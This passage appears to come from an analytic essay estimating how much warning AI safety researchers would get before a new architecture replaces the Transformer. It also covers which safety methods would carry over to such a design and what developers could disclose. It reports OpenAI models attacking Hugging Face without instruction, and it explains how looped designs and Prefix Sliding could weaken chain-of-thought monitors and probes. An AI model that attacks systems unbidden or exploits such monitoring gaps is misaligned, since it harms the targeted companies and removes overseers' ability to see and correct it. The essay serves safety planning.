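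Secrecy shortens the warning without changing how fast the technology develops. Before The Information published leaked details in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, outsiders had no public account of Astra's design. Kahn points out that companies have a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, because doing so makes it harder for others to distil the model by training a smaller one on its outputs. American companies have accused Chinese companies of doing this.

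AI systems that run experiments could also speed up the process, but only the parts that consist of experiments. Suppose a two-year wait consists of one year of research and one year of large training runs, testing and waiting for chips. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the wait falls to 15 months, and no further speed-up of the research could bring it below a year.

### What may lengthen it

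A laboratory that adopts a new design may have to repeat its most expensive training run. Raschka reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model, worked better when trained from scratch than when converted from a finished Transformer. Conversion seems to be cheap for some other designs, as in Amazon's method, so this obstacle is not equally large for every new design.

Hardware tuned to the Transformer can cancel out a new design's modest advantage. If a design needs 15% less compute but runs at 80% of the Transformer's speed on existing chips, training it takes 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, times as long. Looped models mostly avoid this problem because they use the same operations as an ordinary Transformer. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same compute per token, number of parameters and memory use. The looped models needed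 an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

Alexander thinks leading laboratories won't risk an untested design while scaling up the old one still works. Tworek's count of three or four serious attempts in seven years at OpenAI supports him. But if Astra does use loops, OpenAI changed its architecture while its models were still improving quickly. Laboratories are probably much more reluctant to replace the Transformer than to modify it, so safety researchers can expect less warning of modifications.

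### The case for a very short warning

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that the next important design could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence (ability far beyond humans' in nearly every field) within two years. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence. He expects a learning algorithm similar to the brain's to reach it, and guesses that the final stage of research would take 0 to 30 person-years. By his account, the same stage takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

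His argument starts from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The plan for the whole brain fits in the genome, and people learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to the cortex's design. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm that can learn almost anything must exist, and that AI researchers haven't found it.

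The speed comes from a difference in how the systems learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, Byrnes believes, limits how capable they can become. An algorithm that works things out for itself would look useless for longer. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to play as well as a skilled person was hard, but going from there to far beyond any human took very little extra effort.

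Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Tens of thousands of groups could then train one, and they would face little pressure to sell an early version to pay for the next. Superintelligence might arrive before anyone deploys a product. He challenges those who expect a smoother path to name a bottleneck that would let the design do impressive things but hold it back through hundreds of person-years of further work.

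Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but gives less detail about the mechanism. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. He thought it could be a small change to the language-model architecture or something completely new, and that by default everyone would die less than a year after it was found.

His forecasts for language models have held up poorly. He expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring mostly subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in benchmark scores. He said his predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Byrnes had used that hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an undiscovered elegant solution, while predicting that language models would remain research tools like a search engine. These results weaken the claim that a new design is necessary,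 but they provide much less evidence about how fast one would become dangerous if it came.

### The replies, and what the record supports

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers an argument much like Byrnes's, that if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, finding it might produce a huge jump. Its answer is that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even for an invention, and if simple inventions tended to cause jumps that earlier searches had missed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

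AI Impacts calls the base rate of sudden jumps "extremely low", which is a fair description of the chance in any one year. Its larger investigation found big, robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends, but those trends covered long periods and were selected because they seemed to include abrupt changes. Neither is a good estimate of the rate for AI.

Other critics compare the speedup that a sudden breakthrough would require with the speedups from past ones. If dangerous AI is eight years away at the current pace, a new design would have to make progress eight times as fast to get there in one year. By one critic's estimate, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope of progress in language modelling by less than a factor of two, and reasoning models raised the slope of Epoch AI's capabilities index by a factor of 2.3. These critics also expect early versions of a new design to work badly,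 which would give people time to notice them.

The table fits part of Byrnes's view, that designs can stay obscure for decades and then take over in a year or two. Convolution is the best example. Most vision researchers ignored it in 2011 and used it by 2013, after three people trained a convolutional network on two gaming graphics cards. But that network was only three to six years ahead of the trend on one benchmark. None of the five designs went from obscure to superhuman across many fields, and each took at least 11 months to go from demonstration to use, unless we choose a very late date for the demonstration of recurrent depth.

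In Ruthenis's scenario, catastrophe comes less than a year after discovery. Even the Transformer took nearly three years to get from idea to GPT-3, though with today's computing power it might have taken months. The record therefore makes his timing look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Today's computing power would also make a new design's first jump in capability larger.

Byrnes would object that the historical record is the wrong evidence to use. He attributes the long series of improvements in language models to their dependence on data and compute, a dependence his brain-like design would mostly avoid. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a design exists, and data on five adoption lags can't resolve that question.

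Alexander expects a new design to start where the old one stalls. Diffusion fits this well, since it only just overtook adversarial networks on small photographs in 2020. The Transformer doesn't fit, and neither does convolution, since AlexNet was far ahead of its rivals. Alexander also expects laboratories to need a few months, which is shorter than most lags in the table, though today's computing power makes this more plausible than it would have been in 2017.

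For planning, one to two years of warning after a convincing demonstration seems a reasonable central guess, though a few months is a serious possibility. The chance of the scenario Byrnes describes is much harder to estimate. If it happened, preparation specific to the design would have to begin while the design still looked unimportant.

### Which safety work carries over

Behavioural tests carry over best to a new architecture, because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it misbehaves when given a planted opportunity (a honeypot) while working on hard hacking problems, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. None of these tests depends on how many times the layers run. However, Byrnes points out that a model that keeps learning might fail at something dangerous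 during the test and work out how to do it later.

Security mostly carries over too. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, is useful whatever the model's architecture, but it has to keep up with the model's abilities. Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). But the asset that most needs protection today is the weights, an enormous file that is expensive to produce. If Byrnes is right about compute, it would instead be an algorithm that a departing employee could remember.

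Whether rules for developers still work for a new architecture depends on what triggers them. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A design with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 could match the smallest of those models using 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rule would not apply to it. Rules based on what a model can do, or on which company builds it, would work better. They would still miss a new design from a group that no regulator is watching, which is why Byrnes expects little from monitoring large data centres.

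Reading written reasoning is much more vulnerable to architectural change, because it works only if important steps have to pass through text. It is also hard to replace. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Besides loops, Kahn describes another threat called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the latest few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of those in between. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, so safety teams need alternatives even if the Transformer stays.

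Tools tied to particular network internals carry over worst to a new architecture. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect something such as deception from the activity in one layer. In a looped model, the same layer runs several times on each token, and a probe trained on one pass may misread the next. A pure state-space model has no attention weights to inspect. Researchers who have the new model's weights could probably train new probes fairly quickly, but they would have to map its circuits in detail from scratch.

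### What a year of warning is worth

A year of warning covers more progress than it used to. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year (12/3.6 = 3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10). If models can do tasks that take a person three working days at the time of the warning, they can do tasks that take about six working weeks when the new design arrives a year later. A safety method tested only on the earlier models might fail on the later ones even if the architecture had stayed the same.

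| Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 9% |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 46% |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 77% |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100-fold |

These figures assume that the trend continues, that the new design adds nothing to it, and that safety research doesn't speed up. If AI also made safety research ten times as fast, a year of warning would allow far more safety work than it did in 2012.

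### Amodei's waiting periods

The 14-, 60- and 90-day rows correspond to waits that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed or adopted. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for frontier models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The developer of such a model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

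Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effects for the AI Futures Project. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Using the 14-day wait throughout would reduce these delays to about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are medians of wide distributions, and calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

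The waits are short compared with the one to three years between demonstration and use. But a safety team can do more with a finished model than with a guess about what a developer might build. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release. If outside testers got access from the start, a 14-day wait would give them nearly five times as long, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would give them 20 to 30 times as long.

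The proposed wait has gaps as a response to a new architecture. It applies only to more capable models, so it would not cover a model that was much harder to monitor but no more capable. It restricts only the use of the model to develop other models, so it does not delay a public release. Outsiders would also learn nothing about the design from the wait alone. Other parts of Amodei's outline fill some of these gaps, including risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a frontier model, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

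The larger disagreement is about whether a few months would be enough. Amodei opposes a general pause and believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland and his colleagues think that would take many years of slower progress. They want companies to pause AI research soon while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Byrnes doubts that deliberate delay could gain more than months, even if one group had a long lead and kept its algorithm secret.

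### What to monitor and what to disclose

A safety team could keep a short list of designs that have convincing small demonstrations and test each one at several sizes, since testing only the smallest could lead the team to drop a design that does well in larger models. Mixture-of-Recursions, for example, is a looped design that varies the number of loops for each token. In the 2025 paper on it, the ordinary Transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. According to Raschka, the looped design caught up in larger models and often did better.

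For frontier models whose design is secret, behaviour offers some clues. The team could measure how hard a problem each new model can solve without writing out its reasoning, using fresh questions so that memory doesn't help. A sudden rise would be a good reason to ask the developer whether the architecture had changed, though it would not prove that it had. Shorter written reasoning is a weaker clue, because stronger models tend to write less anyway.

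Developers could give outsiders much more time by disclosing a few facts:

- the greatest number of sequential steps a model can take between pieces of readable text, and how they counted them
- whether it carries unreadable information from one token to the next
- whether anyone can increase the number of loops after training
- how well existing monitors work on it compared with its predecessor
- when the company first used it internally

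When a company discloses matters as much as what it discloses. If training, refinement and testing take six months, disclosure at the start of training gives outsiders six months' warning instead of the none they would get from disclosure at release. Amodei's proposed risk assessments at the start of training would be a natural place for these facts, but only if companies had to publish the assessments or share them with outside researchers. Evaluators bound by confidentiality could use the warning themselves but could not share it.

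Publishing a new design in full could backfire. Byrnes argues that progress would become even more abrupt if word got out about how a powerful new kind of AI works, because many groups could copy it. Disclosing a limit on unreadable steps would reveal much less. Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's shows that a company can share something relevant without revealing how to build the model, though he made it only after the leak and gave no absolute figure. A shared standard of the kind Kokotajlo has asked for could require companies to give an actual number, counted by a common method, before they use a model internally.
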